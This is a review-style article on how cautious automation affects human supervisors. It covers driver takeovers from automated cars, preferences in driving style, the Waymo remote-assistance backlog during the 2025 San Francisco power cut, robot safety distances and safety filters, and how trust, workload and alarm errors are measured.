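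Zhong and colleagues then trained a new controller by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. The controller chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second, and the training program deducts points when the car:

- drives differently from a simulated human driver, measured by the same difference that adds to distrust in the accumulation model;
- makes changes in speed larger than those of the car ahead, or leads the car behind to do so;
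- reaches 60 miles per hour or lets the gap to the car ahead fall to zero.

The penalty for a small gap applies only when the gap reaches zero and the cars collide. At one metre, the controller loses points only to the extent that its gap differs from the one the simulated human would have kept. The controller therefore takes its safety margin from the human model and has no minimum gap of its own, so a real car would also need a safety filter.

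In 2,000 simulated runs, the new controller led to over 12% fewer takeovers than the one from the driving simulator, and 30% fewer than a controller fitted to data from real automated cars. No new people drove with it; the simulated drivers took over according to the accumulation model, and the controller had been trained to reduce the quantity that this model adds up. The reductions therefore show that the training worked. Whether real drivers would also take over less depends on how well the model describes them, and the original experiment is weak evidence that it describes them well.

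### Should a car drive as its driver does?

The new controller is based on the assumption that drivers want automation to behave like a human driver. Many designers go further and try to copy each individual driver. Findings are mixed on whether people want this.

Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, found support for matching a car's driving style to its driver's. They used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, leaving out the moderate ones, who were about 30% of those who completed it. Each participant rode in one of two simulated cars, an aggressive one that averaged 52 miles per hour where the limit was 45, or a defensive one that averaged 45. When a slow car ahead braked, the time to collision was 2.5 seconds for the aggressive car and 4.5 seconds for the defensive one. Both cars could handle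 all 12 situations in the test without crashing, so none of the takeovers were necessary for safety.

| Driver | Car | Takeovers per person | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| Aggressive | Defensive | 2.75 | 5.00 |
| Defensive | Aggressive | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| Defensive | Defensive | 1.00 | 6.13 |

On average, both groups had more trust in the car that matched their own driving style and took over from it less often. The evidence is much stronger for the defensive drivers, who took over significantly less from the defensive car than from the aggressive one (*p* = 0.03) and trusted it significantly more (*p* = 0.04). The aggressive drivers averaged 2.00 takeovers from the aggressive car and 2.75 from the defensive one, which is a small difference with only eight people in each group. Ma and Zhang also report that aggressive drivers took over from the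 defensive car significantly more often than defensive drivers did, but the test statistic they give, 0.94, is too small to support this.

The aggressive drivers felt equally safe in both cars, rating each 5.88 on a scale from 0 to 8. If they did object more to the defensive car, they probably disliked it rather than thought it was dangerous. Some drivers took over on an open road just to accelerate.

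Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), in *Should my car drive as I do?*, also found that most drivers preferred their own driving style or a similar one, though some preferred a different one. Participants first overtook other cars by hand in a simulator, then returned later to compare several styles of automated overtaking. All of them disliked styles that combined a small safety margin with high acceleration.

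*Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives more detail on what appear to be the same experiments. Forty-one drivers overtook 25 times in each of three situations, and 35 of them returned to compare driving styles, trying three at a time and naming the best and the worst. A style's score is how often drivers named it best, minus how often they named it worst, divided by how often they rated it. A style that was always named best would score 1.

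| Left lane | Style most popular overall | Style predicted for each driver |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Car at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Fitting the style to the driver made little difference when the lane was empty but a large difference when it had fast traffic. A single default may therefore be good enough in easy conditions. The researchers do not report testing their predictions on new drivers, so the scores for the predicted style may be too favourable.

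The predicted style also did not always match the driver's own. People who overtook with short gaps and sharp sideways movements wanted larger gaps and gentler movements from the automation. This agrees with the other side of the dispute, which holds that aggressive and defensive drivers alike prefer defensive automation. Schwager and colleagues cite two studies for that view, Basu and colleagues (2017), who used a driving simulator, and Yusof and colleagues (2016), whose participants sat in a passenger or back seat.

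### What could reconcile the findings

People may be wrong about how they drive. In the simulator study that found a preference for defensive driving, participants preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively. These people would say that a car should drive as they do, even though comparing their choice with a recording of their driving would suggest that they want a more cautious car.

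Words such as "defensive" also cover very different behaviour. The defensive car in Ma and Zhang's experiment drove at the speed limit, which is less annoying than driving so slowly that the driver is late for a meeting. In *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* (2021), Lee, Liu and colleagues tested aggressive, moderate and conservative styles at intersections. According to Ma and Zhang's account of the results, most moderate drivers trusted the moderate car more than either of the others, a preference that a comparison of only the two extremes could not have revealed.

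In that experiment, participants pressed the gas pedal to signal higher trust and the brake pedal to signal lower trust. In the accumulation model, however, a driver who takes over from a slow car has built up distrust. An impatient driver who presses the gas pedal to take over could therefore count as trusting in one study and distrustful in the other.

A person's role in the car probably matters too. Back-seat passengers have no pedals and may be in no hurry, so they lose little by preferring a gentle ride. Commuters who drive the same road every day notice each delay and can press the accelerator.

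Engineers may find it most useful to consider speed and distance separately. The Porsche commuters mostly wanted more speed on open roads and seldom complained about the gap to the car in front. The drivers who overtook with short gaps wanted automation to keep longer ones. Many people may therefore want a car that drives faster than the Porsche function but leaves longer gaps than they do themselves. A single scale from defensive to aggressive cannot describe that combination, and none of the experiments discussed here varied speed and distance separately while counting takeovers.

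Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) write in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people can settle on a stable preference when they adjust an automated car's driving style themselves, but that it is unclear whether this preference corresponds to how they drive by hand.

### When the gap closes too fast

Data from real roads suggest that engineers should be careful about shortening the following gap. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They reviewed the recordings by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or went on following another car, excluding turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. In at least 2,031 of these, about a third, the car was closing in on the one ahead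 when the assistance switched off.

Wang and Zhou built a model of human braking to find out whether these cars had closed in faster than a person would have allowed. The model relies mainly on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the distance left. A car that closes at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.1 per second at 50 metres and 0.2 at 25 metres. The researchers fitted the model to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and kept following the same car. They then applied it to periods of assisted driving to simulate what a person would have done over the next second. Drivers were more likely to switch the assistance off when the real car allowed more looming than the simulated person.

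This finding is an association. The model may set too cautious a standard because it learned from drivers who had just taken over and may have been braking harder than usual. The recordings cannot show whether the assistance would have braked in time by itself, so these takeovers may include both necessary and unnecessary interventions.

The situation usually became more dangerous just after the driver took over. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A car that lets the gap shrink until its driver takes over therefore usually leaves the driver to handle the most dangerous moment.

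The contrast with the Porsche commuters is partly due to how the researchers collected their data. Wang and Zhou included only takeovers in which the assistance switched off. In the Porsche, pressing the brake switches the function off, but pressing the gas pedal overrides it only until the driver lets go. Data on switch-offs from cars that work this way will therefore overrepresent drivers who wanted more caution. The commuting study recorded both kinds of takeover, but it covered only 17 drivers and mostly rural roads.

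An adaptive car could raise its speed on an empty road, up to the legal limit, after a few consistent corrections from the driver, but require much stronger evidence before following another car more closely.

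## Unnecessary stops, corrections and requests made by the machine

Caution can lead a driver to press the gas pedal because the car seems too slow. It can also create work through the machine's own needless stops and requests, even when no supervisor has misjudged anything. How often these happen depends largely on how much certainty engineers require before the machine acts alone.

### When a machine requests help

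Developers generally program driverless cars to stop and request remote help when the software has low confidence about what to do, according to Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University expert on self-driving safety quoted in Fortune (2025). In the simplest version, the software estimates the chance that its plan is wrong and requests help when that chance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold is stricter because the car requests help at a smaller estimated chance of error.

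Suppose that a car comes to 1,000 intersections where the traffic lights have failed. These numbers are invented. At 900 of the intersections the chance of an error is 0.1%, at 80 it is 1%, at 15 it is 10% and at 5 it is 40%. Without any help, the car would make 5.2 errors on average. If remote agents always answer correctly, the threshold has these effects:

| The car sends a request when the chance of an error is above | Requests | Needless requests | Errors that remain |
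|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 20 | 16.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 95.7 | 0.9 |
| 0% (every intersection) | 1,000 | 994.8 | 0 |

Each successive reduction in the threshold adds more needless requests for every error it prevents. Lowering it from 20% to 5% adds 9, the next reduction adds 99, and the last adds 999.

The best threshold for requesting help follows the same rule as a supervisor's decision to step in. If an error is 100 times as bad as a request, the machine should ask when the chance of an error exceeds 1%. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for how disruptive a request is at the time. On a quiet afternoon a request takes a few seconds of an agent's time, while on a busy one the car may block an intersection for half an hour before anyone answers.

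The table's figures also depend on agents always being right. Suppose they answer one request in 100 wrongly and the car follows the wrong answer. Requests at the 900 easiest intersections would then lead to 9 errors, whereas the car alone would have made 0.9. Beyond a certain point, a stricter threshold therefore makes the car less safe as well as slower.

Some companies' vehicles request help when a rule requires it, as well as when they are uncertain. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, says in its letter to Markey that its agents suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Under such a rule, the number of requests depends on how many manoeuvres the company has approved in advance, and a vehicle may need approval for a manoeuvre it could perform well.

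### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote agent before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage produced "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. Agents fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

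Waymo said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

Some of the 7,000 crossings may have followed a confirmation, so they do not show that the requests were needless. Waymo's account does not include how many requests the cars made or how often an agent's answer changed what a car did. The company has since arranged for its cars to cross dark lights without confirmation in a large outage, which suggests that it considers most of those checks unnecessary.

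The number of cars that got stuck is also unclear. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a Waymo attorney declined to give the number at a hearing before the state regulator in January, calling it a "trade secret". The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, put it at almost 1,600 stoppages. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Both figures could be right, since most cars pulled over elsewhere and people probably did not report every blocked intersection.

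The backlog also affected emergency services. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests from cars seeking confirmation at dark traffic lights.

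### How the backlog grows

The total work may not have been large. Two months later, Waymo had 70 agents on duty worldwide. That many agents could have handled the 7,000 crossings in under two hours if each crossing had taken a minute of an agent's time, the requests had arrived evenly, and no other city had needed help. The difficulty was that many cars sent requests at once.

Too many requests can quickly stop a fleet. Take a hypothetical company with 300 vehicles and four remote agents. On an ordinary day, each vehicle makes 0.5 requests an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer on average. The 150 requests an hour take up the time of 2.5 agents, so four can manage comfortably. If the requests arrive at random and vary in length, about a third have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 13 seconds.

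During a power cut, each vehicle makes 10 requests an hour while it is moving. That would be 3,000 requests an hour for the whole fleet, and four agents can answer only 240. The company would need 50 agents to keep up.

In practice the backlog stops growing, because a vehicle that is waiting for an answer does not send new requests. But by then most of the fleet is standing still. The agents release four vehicles a minute, and each drives for six minutes on average before it meets another dark light. The number of moving vehicles therefore levels off at 24, with the other 276 stopped. In each cycle, a vehicle then waits 68 minutes for an agent, spends one minute with the agent and drives for six minutes. The fleet would approach this state quickly, with only about 47 vehicles still moving after 15 minutes.

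The company might have chosen its threshold years earlier, when it had 20 vehicles. It might already have employed four agents then, to cover breaks and unexpected problems. They can answer 240 requests an hour, and the load compares as follows:

| | Requests in an ordinary hour | Requests in an hour of a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 vehicles | 10 | 200 |
| 300 vehicles | 150 | up to 3,000 |

The early fleet would have come through a power cut with some delays, so its engineers could reasonably have concluded that the checks worked. As the fleet grew, they would have seen no sign of a problem in ordinary traffic. When vehicles run into unrelated problems, the number of requests per hour averages 150 with a standard deviation of about 12, so an hour with 240 would practically never occur. A power cut gives every vehicle the same problem at the same time, so the usual variation can't be used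 to predict how many requests it will cause.

Hiring 46 more agents would solve the problem, but they would have almost nothing to do on other days. The company could instead relax the threshold as the queue gets longer. If vehicles sent only one in twenty requests during a power cut, the load would fall from 3,000 an hour to 150. Vehicles could also withdraw requests that they resolve themselves, but they would have to withdraw 92% of them before four agents could keep up with a moving fleet. Answering the question once and sending the answer to all 300 vehicles would take much less work.

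### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo chose something close to this last solution. At a hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent a similar backlog, but only if someone at Waymo has recognised the problem. A wrong instruction would also reach every car at once, whereas an agent's mistake normally affects one.

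Koopman called the December failure an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations that would include backup capacity for a catastrophic failure.

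In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that companies may also be poor at sorting and assigning requests when they receive more than they can handle, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. He pointed out that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck in a line, an agent may free all of them by helping the first, but a system that treats each car separately would not prioritize that one.

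Smith also criticizes what a car does while it waits, and he wants the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum for the safe state that an automated vehicle must reach by itself. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should count as less automated than Waymo claims. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A vehicle that keeps moving or parks out of the way while it waits takes up an agent's time but does not block the road, so engineers can set a stricter threshold for its requests.

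CBS News instead attributed the December stoppages to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from Waymo. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators required one. Waymo said the requests did get through and overwhelmed the agents. Both could have happened in different parts of the city. The remedy depends on the cause, because more agents would shorten a queue of requests but could not help a car without a connection.

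Waymo has published little about its request rate since. In its February 2026 letter to Markey, the company said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time but gave no figure. It also wrote that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how well its cars drive. That may be true, but the number of simultaneous requests clearly mattered on the night of the power cut.

Other figures that Waymo published that month allow an upper limit on the average time agents spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. The agents therefore spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 11 seconds per mile. The true average must be lower, since agents also have idle time and other duties such as responding to collisions. This load is modest, but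 the invented company's load was also modest on an ordinary day.

In July 2026, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for stricter standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock at the city's Fourth of July celebrations (ABC7 News, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). Holiday crowds can cause gridlock without a power cut, so the incident does not show that the changes for dark traffic lights failed.

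### Stopping for a person nearby

Industrial robots can stop needlessly without sending anyone a request. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, allows robots to share a workspace with people in several ways. In a monitored stop, the robot halts whenever somebody enters its zone and resumes when they leave. Under speed and separation monitoring, people may enter while the robot works, but it limits its speed and keeps its distance from them.

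Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, compared the two. They calculated the protective distance around the zone for the monitored stop with a formula from another standard, ISO 13855:

*S* = *K* · *T* + *C*.

*K* is the assumed maximum speed of an approaching person, *T* is the time from when the person moves until the robot stands still, and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before being detected. The researchers set *K* to 2.0 metres per second. Their robot needed up to 174 milliseconds to stop, and the sensors, software and controls added another 12, so *T* was 0.186 seconds. *C* was zero because cameras tracked markers on the person's body. The distance was therefore 2.0 × 0.186 = 0.372 metres.

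Slower sensors, with a delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 12, would raise *T* to 0.274 seconds and the distance to about 0.55 metres.

The formula is cautious because most people reach for an object at well below 2 metres per second. At half that speed, half the distance would be enough. But the main reason for needless stops in the experiment was the shape of the zone, which covered the robot's whole workspace plus 0.372 metres on every side. The robot therefore stopped even when its arm was at one end and the person's hand was at the other.

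Separation monitoring avoids this by measuring from the arm itself. The distance must then also include how far the arm moves while braking, which adds at most 0.075 metres at its top speed of 0.43 metres per second, for a total of about 0.45 metres. If the arm is moving at 0.1 metres per second and can stop in 60 milliseconds (an invented figure), 0.15 metres is enough. The robot can therefore keep working close to a person if it slows down first.

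Pereira and colleagues' version repeatedly checks a short plan to take one more step along the robot's path and then stop completely. The computer calculates all the space the arm could occupy during this plan and all the space the person could reach in the same time. If the two do not overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that passed this check in the previous round. This resembles a predictive safety filter, except that the robot changes only its speed and never leaves its path.

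Twenty-eight people aged 22 to 30, with little or no experience of robots, tested one of the two methods. Each fetched jigsaw pieces one at a time from the base of a moving robot arm and assembled the puzzle on a nearby table. They did this 12 times over three separate days.

| | Monitored stop (13 people) | Separation monitoring (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time the robot stood idle or lost by slowing | 56.6 s | 36.2 s |
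| Median time to finish the puzzle | 128.5 s | 137.4 s |
| Wanted more time to adapt to the robot | 1 person | 6 people |

Separation monitoring reduced the robot's lost time by 36%, and the advantage was about the same on the last day as on the first. In a typical trial, the robot lost roughly a quarter of its working time instead of 44%. The people did not work significantly faster or slower.

Participants felt equally safe with both methods after one trial. After 12 trials, both groups felt safer than before, but the monitored-stop group felt significantly safer than the other group (*p* = 0.01). The researchers suggest that this was because the robot stopped earlier and farther away. A robot that keeps moving near someone's hand may be just as safe by calculation, but the person has to rely on that calculation. The results do not show how trust was affected, because the items meant to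 measure it were not consistent enough to form a usable scale.

Only one person in each group found it annoying when the robot waited for them. But the participants had no stake in how much the robot produced, and a factory worker with a production target may mind every stop.

San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano write in *You Can Go Your Own Way, but Keep Me Informed* that workers sometimes stay away from a robot to avoid triggering its slow-down. These workers add their own margin to the robot's safety margin, an inconvenience that a count of stops would miss. The paper mentions this behavior as background and does not measure how common it is.

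One proposal is to let the robot work at full speed and stop only when contact is imminent, while a headset uses images and sound to mark the danger zones around it. In a pilot study, eight people carried documents to a table they shared with such a robot, three times each. Two of them entered the innermost zone once, for 0.4 and 1.1 seconds, and the robot stopped. Participants said they felt safe, though two found the display gave too much information. The pilot did not compare this robot with an ordinary one, so it shows only that the idea is workable. The approach also shifts most of the responsibility for safety to the worker, who may be tired or distracted.

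### Correcting a human driver

In simulated racing, a cautious machine intervenes by correcting the driver. Oh and colleagues' experiment, which compared a gentle safety filter with one that overrides the driver at the last moment, also recorded how often each filter acted. The 83 participants drove a racing car on a simulated Silverstone circuit against one opponent. Twenty-nine had the gentle filter, 29 the last-moment filter and 25 no assistance. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten in their assigned condition and five more without help. In the middle session, all participants knew only that an AI might assist them, so that expecting help would affect the groups equally.

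The gentle filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-moment filter, but its average change to the driver's steering and pedals was about 40% smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale). Drivers rated the gentle filter higher even though it corrected them more often, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of how intrusive a safety filter feels.

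Some of the corrections were probably unnecessary, because the driver would have gotten around the corner without them. Identifying those corrections would require letting the driver continue uncorrected.

Drivers with the gentle filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but did not have significantly fewer collisions. The two filters did not differ significantly on either measure. Oh and colleagues note that they could not guarantee that the car would avoid collisions. A filter that allowed for an opponent deliberately swerving into the car would make overtaking impossible, so they accepted a narrower safety margin.

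Unassisted drivers rated their sense of control highest on average, but not significantly higher than drivers with the gentle filter did. Drivers with the last-moment filter felt less in control in the second session than in the first. Drivers with the gentle filter were more satisfied than unassisted drivers.

The unassisted group also rated the "AI assistant", although it did not exist. Drivers found the gentle filter significantly more trustworthy and competent than this imaginary assistant. Ratings for the last-moment filter did not differ significantly from those for the imaginary assistant, except that drivers found the filter less predictable. A filter can evidently prevent accidents without drivers finding it more trustworthy or competent than an imaginary one.

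The simulator had no moving platform, so drivers could see a jerk on the screen but not feel it. Abrupt corrections would probably be even less welcome in a real car. Both filters displayed arrows showing how they had changed the driver's input, and the corrections might have been more confusing without them.

The racing drivers preferred frequent, gentle corrections, while Pereira and colleagues' participants felt safer with a robot that simply stopped. The difference may lie in what the machine interrupts. The racing filter interfered with the drivers' steering, so an abrupt correction took control away from them. The robot arm interrupted only its own work, so the person beside it lost nothing when it stopped.

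## Effects on trust, operator strain and perceived performance

A cautious machine may make people feel safer without making their work easier, and they may intervene less often without trusting it more. An experiment's ability to detect these differences depends on what the researchers measure, and each of the usual measures is incomplete.

### What the measures miss

Trust questionnaires often cover more than safety. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reprints the Muir questionnaire, whose five questions cover how properly the robot does its job, how predictable it is from moment to moment, how far a person can count on it, how consistently it responds to similar circumstances, and how much the person trusts it overall. A robot that always turns early could gain points on the two questions about predictability and consistency, even if its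 supervisor still doubts that it detects every obstacle.

Some researchers separate cognitive trust (confidence in a robot's competence) from affective trust (closer to an emotional bond). In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 79% of participants whose robot was attentive but less competent still reported high affective trust. If people see a robot's caution as attentiveness, caution might also raise their affective trust.

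A questionnaire at the end of a session reduces it to a single value. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) instead gave participants a slider they could move at any time, so the researchers could see which events coincided with a change. But an untouched slider is hard to interpret, because the participant may be content or just busy.

Takeovers and monitoring indicate how much operators rely on a system, and they are only loosely related to trust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants' trust in an automated adviser had a correlation of 0.45 with how often they took its advice, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Trust and reliance can also change separately. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that explanations raised trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 out of 7, while participants agreed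 with its recommendations about as often as before (88% against 86%).

The usual measure of operator strain is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the operator's own success at the task. Many studies average the six answers, so if a slow robot reduced time pressure and increased frustration by the same amount, the average would not change. The question about success concerns the operator, so it cannot replace a rating of how well the machine performed.

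Physiological measures can be taken without interrupting the work. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* describes an experiment that recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, as a robot arm approached 41 volunteers. The arm moved at 0.5 to 1 metre per second and stopped 10 to 50 centimetres away. Skin conductance shows that a person is aroused but not why, so a supervisor's reading might rise because of the robot or because three others need attention.

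Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, compared physiological signals with facial expressions as ways to estimate how safe people felt, and the physiological signals gave better predictions. But they trained both methods on participants' own ratings, so at best the methods could only reproduce the questionnaire results.

Ratings of a machine's performance can reflect its manner as much as its results. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) compared a robot that offered help and encouragement with one that only answered questions. Among participants who could communicate adequately with their robot, those given the encouraging one trusted it more, but the two groups did not differ reliably in puzzle accuracy. The study was a small pilot without fully random assignment. Still, opinions alone would have suggested an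 improvement that the task results did not show.

### Three reasons for a falling count

Suppose a supervisor watches a robot approach obstacles 100 times, and the robot fails to detect the obstacle 10 times. The engineers then widen the safety margin, and interventions fall from 30 to 15. The figures below are invented, and each of the last three rows would produce that fall.

| | Needed interventions | False positives | Missed interventions |
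|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| The supervisor trusts the robot more and waits for stronger evidence | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| The supervisor watches only half the time | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The robot is easier to read | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting interventions. Counting missed interventions would identify the robot that is easier to read, but both greater trust and reduced attention can cause misses. To separate these, researchers could track the supervisor's eye movements or add a second task and see whether performance on it improves. They also need real or staged failures, because a supervisor who has stopped watching makes no visible errors until something goes wrong.

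### False alarms and misses

Research on automated alarms has used second tasks in this way for decades. An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or stay silent during a failure, which is a miss. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence enough to turn to other work "reliance", a narrower sense of that word than the one used so far.

In principle, each kind of error should affect only one response. False alarms, for example, give people reason to doubt an alarm when it sounds, but not when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while checking a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials.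 One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. The researchers told these last two groups which kind of error to expect.

| | Alarm prone to false alarms | Alarm prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials that were correct | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
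| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Error in the joystick task | 243 | 182 |

Each faulty alarm had one signal that was always right and another that was right 56% of the time, but the reliable signal in one was the unreliable signal in the other. Participants still did worse with the false alarms. They responded more slowly to a true alarm, and their *d*′ was significantly below the 3.03 of the group without an alarm. Joystick error did not differ significantly between the two faulty alarms.

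False alarms also made people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. Participants in that group did the joystick task significantly worse than those with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as faulty. They also consider that people may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. Looking early would have been sensible, because an alarm sounded in nine trials out of ten, but it did not make their responses faster.

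The misses did less harm because participants compensated for them. They overlooked only 5% of the failures the alarm missed but accepted 35% of the false alarms. With a miss-prone alarm, they kept checking the gauge because they knew they could not rely on the alarm's silence.

Eye tracking gives some support to the finding about silence. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues studied people flying a simulated drone with an alarm for system failures. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that experiment drew participants' gaze towards the instruments and away from their other tasks.

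Studies disagree about which error is worse for trust. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research indicating that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a target-recognition aid with many false alarms received about as much trust as one with few false alarms and the same overall reliability. Dixon and colleagues measured speed and accuracy rather than trust ratings, so their result does not contradict these findings, since a person may still trust an aid that gives false alarms but work more slowly because of them.

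The consequences of an error probably matter too. In the joystick experiment, both errors had similar consequences for participants, but *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a train's failure to detect a person can kill, whereas a false alarm may only cause a delay. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored road warnings whether reliability was high or low. The paper also cites earlier simulator studies that disagree about whether false alarms make drivers respond less.

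### From alarms to a cautious robot

A needless request for help is the form of caution most like a false alarm. In the invented fleet at the dark intersections, the second-strictest threshold produced 100 requests, but only about 4 were needed. Such requests would be right far less often than the alarms in the joystick experiment. A remote agent cannot ignore them, because the car is waiting, but may start to approve the car's plan without looking closely, even when a rare request needs real thought.

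When a car brakes for a danger that does not exist, drivers can also see the error and might well lose confidence in the car's braking. But an alarm leaves the decision to the person, whereas a car that brakes has already acted, and the driver has to undo it. The joystick experiment is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a driver would press the gas pedal.

A robot that passes every box at a wide distance makes neither error. Its early turn is a reliable sign that the supervisor doesn't need to intervene, which should free the supervisor's attention for other robots. But the turn can mislead the supervisor if the robot swings wide of one box and fails to detect another behind it.

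The error rates also limit the comparison. The faulty alarms in the joystick experiment were wrong in 40% of trials, and participants knew in advance what kind of error to expect, whereas a supervisor whose robot fails once in a thousand approaches has little chance to learn how it fails.

### People who share the robot's space

Evidence that people like robots to keep more distance applies mainly to people standing nearby, who may worry about being hit. A supervisor at a screen worries about the robot and its task instead.

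Passing distance has a large effect on the comfort of people walking near a robot. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, participants walked past a mobile robot or overtook it 48 times and rated their comfort after each trial. Comfort rose with passing distance, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

Distance mattered much less for people's impression of the robot's character. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot arm either slowed down or sped up while avoiding 111 people, starting at either a short or a long distance. Each person experienced all four combinations. The slowing robot seemed more hesitant (*p* < 0.001), weaker, more fragile and rougher. On a four-point scale from confident to hesitant, it scored about 2.5 and the accelerating robot about 2.2. Distance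 had no significant effect on any of these impressions.

Neither speed nor distance significantly affected workload, which averaged about 2.5 in all four conditions. The interaction may have been too easy to cause strain with any version of the robot. The researchers did not measure trust or perceived safety, so a robot that slows down may seem hesitant and still feel safer. The result suggests that slowing and keeping a distance affect people differently, even though engineers might use either to make a robot more cautious.

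Speed and distance can also be combined in a single score. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, use a safety score that equals

[(distance − stopping distance − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ,

limited to between 0 and 1. Distances are in metres, and 0.46 and 3.7 mark the limits of what researchers on personal space call intimate and social distance. The exponent ρ describes the person. A higher ρ gives a lower score at the same distance, so it represents somebody who wants more room.

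Suppose a robot travels at 0.75 m/s, can brake at 0.5 m/s² (an invented figure), and has to keep the score at 0.3 or above. It must stay about 1.3 metres from a person whose ρ is 0.5, 2.0 metres if ρ is 1, and 2.8 metres if ρ is 2. At 0.3 m/s, it could come as close as 1.5 metres to the person whose ρ is 1. In effect, this is a margin for people who share the robot's space, fitted from questionnaire answers instead of interventions.

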